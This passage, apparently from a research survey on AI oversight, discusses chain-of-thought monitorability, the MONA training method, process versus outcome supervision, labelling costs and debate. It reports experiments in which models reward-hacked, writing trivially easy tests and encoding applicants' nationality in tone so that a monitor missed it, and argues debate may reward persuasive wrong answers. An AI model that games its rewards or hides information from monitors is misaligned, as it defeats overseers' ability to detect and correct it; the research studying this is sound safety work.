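Developers may not need to make this trade-off when a model's written reasoning is already readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning of several frontier models, and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models scored high on both. Emmons and colleagues say their method does not replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor. With models whose reasoning is already readable, developers mainly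 have to avoid practices that would make it less so, such as penalties that distort the reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, reports that developers can replace a model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total.

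### Plans that an overseer can approve

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, accept a possible loss of performance openly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn a long plan that nobody understands. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards an action only for its immediate result $r_t$ and for an overseer's opinion $r^A_t$ of how useful it will be later:

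$$\text{Ordinary: } \max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ge t} r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_t}\ \big(r_t+r^A_t\big)$$

The overseer must give this opinion without seeing how the plan turns out. The model can still follow long plans, but training favours only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. This should also make failures easier to trace, because each reward comes from one judgement of one action. The MONA experiments tested whether the method prevents reward hacking, but not whether it makes failures easier to trace.

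In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not written.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans from the rewritten text. The data was built so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not flag this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, so the performance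 it lost relative to ordinary training came from using information the overseer did not want it to use.

MONA loses capability when the overseer fails to recognise a good idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty finding such a move. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still mostly detect and correct reward hacking in them.

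These results show that attributability does not always reduce performance. In mathematics, locating errors has improved both the choice of solutions and the training of models. There is a trade-off when developers use learned step scores as the main reward, and probably a modest one when they train for legibility. MONA's design also implies a trade-off for strategies the overseer can't understand, but nobody has measured its size in a frontier model. None of the controlled comparisons of process and outcome rewards here involved training a model nearly as large as DeepSeek's.

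### Labour and computing

The extra labour that process supervision requires is much clearer. Uesato and colleagues calculate that learning from final answers took one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question, while learning from worked solutions took hundreds. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels and used about 800,000 of them. They estimate that choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling made the labels 2.6 times as efficient, which reduces the labour needed.

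Harder problems also take longer to label. The experts who labelled the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify needed at least 16 minutes per step. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take over 200,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work for one person.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work the central challenge for process reward models. Labels from sampled continuations take much less human work, but they often place the error at the wrong step. They also conflict with MONA, because they judge a step by what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

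*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* frames these trade-offs in terms of human time. People could understand most of what an AI system does if they had enough time, but they cannot spend that long on every action, so the aim is better oversight for a given amount of time. In a typical case, someone reviewing a program change could read the agent's whole log and all the relevant code, but rarely has time to.

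Suppose a team has 50 hours a day to review 1,000 changes, or three minutes for each. If tracing a problem properly takes an hour, the team can do it for only 50 changes. A tool that points reviewers to the right step and cuts the work to six minutes would raise this to 500. But if the tool is right only half the time, and reviewers must spend a further hour whenever it is wrong, the average is 36 minutes and the team covers 83. Raising the tool's accuracy from zero to 50% therefore adds far less coverage than raising it from 50% to 100%, at least when reviewers must check everything it suggests.

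An investigator can take weeks to trace a past incident, but an agent waiting for permission to act is idle until the review ends. Labels that arrive late are also less effective for training when the model keeps changing. However, if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do better to buy fewer labels of higher quality, which would make expert step labels more attractive than they are now.

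A trade-off in labelling effort is therefore well established. None of these studies tests whether attributability increases the total resources oversight needs, because none compares the labels and computing it requires with the time it later saves investigators. Fuller agent logs, for instance, may require little more than extra storage and save hours of guesswork.

### Answers that are easier to defend

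A protocol can also lose coverage by requiring reasons that a model cannot give. Recchia and colleagues' example of predicting the next word in a document shows how this could happen in debate. Because debate training rewards winning, the model might learn to choose a word that is easier to defend instead of the most likely word, which it cannot justify.

Suppose a model in a debate can give one of two answers. The first is right 70% of the time but persuades the judge only 40% of the time, because the model cannot explain it. The second is right 20% of the time and persuades the judge 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers would favour the first, but rewarding persuasion favours the second, which lowers accuracy from 70% to 20%. Both debaters might behave as their training encourages, and the transcript would contain a clear argument for the answer less likely to be right.

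Recchia and colleagues expect the problem wherever pattern recognition outperforms explicit reasoning, and think it may grow as questions get harder. Uncertain judges may also rely more on how fluent an argument sounds. Process supervision could have a similar effect, since a labeller might reject a correct step given without a reason. So far this is an argument without measurements to support it. A test would need to compare training for persuasion with training for correctness, using questions with known answers that models answer better than they can explain.

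If debates become less accurate on harder questions, accuracy alone will not show why. Judges may have more trouble following honest arguments, or debaters may be choosing convincing but wrong ones. Telling these causes apart requires solutions with marked errors.

### Tasks and failures left out

Some protocols give up coverage on purpose. Prover-estimator debate rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, and a word limit can leave a critic without room to explain a subtle error. Uesato and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff by letting a model decline the questions on which its reward model was least confident. When it declined 30% of questions, the error rate on the rest fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, compared with a threefold reduction for the version trained only on final answers. The first model's sounder reasoning may have made it easier to tell which answers to withhold.

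Step labels cover only part of what AI systems do. Developers first produced them on a large scale for mathematics, where solutions come in written steps and people can usually agree on whether a step is valid. Recchia and colleagues leave open whether models trained on such labels will find errors in medicine, law or biology. Someone labelling a legal opinion or a business plan would also face DeepSeek's problem of deciding what counts as a step.

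Mathematics may also make outcome supervision look safer than it would be elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues point out that manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction, so a bad process may produce a good score. Outcome supervision also needs a reliable way to check results, which limits its coverage. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback in most other cases. A business plan, for example, may take years to succeed or fail, and many other things will affect the result, but a reviewer can question its assumptions today.

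There is less evidence on coverage than on the other two. Declining questions clearly reduces coverage in exchange for reliability, and fragile arguments are a proven limit of one debate protocol. The danger of favouring defensible answers is untested, and process supervision is mostly untested outside mathematics. It could cover tasks that outcome supervision cannot, in which case attributability would increase coverage.
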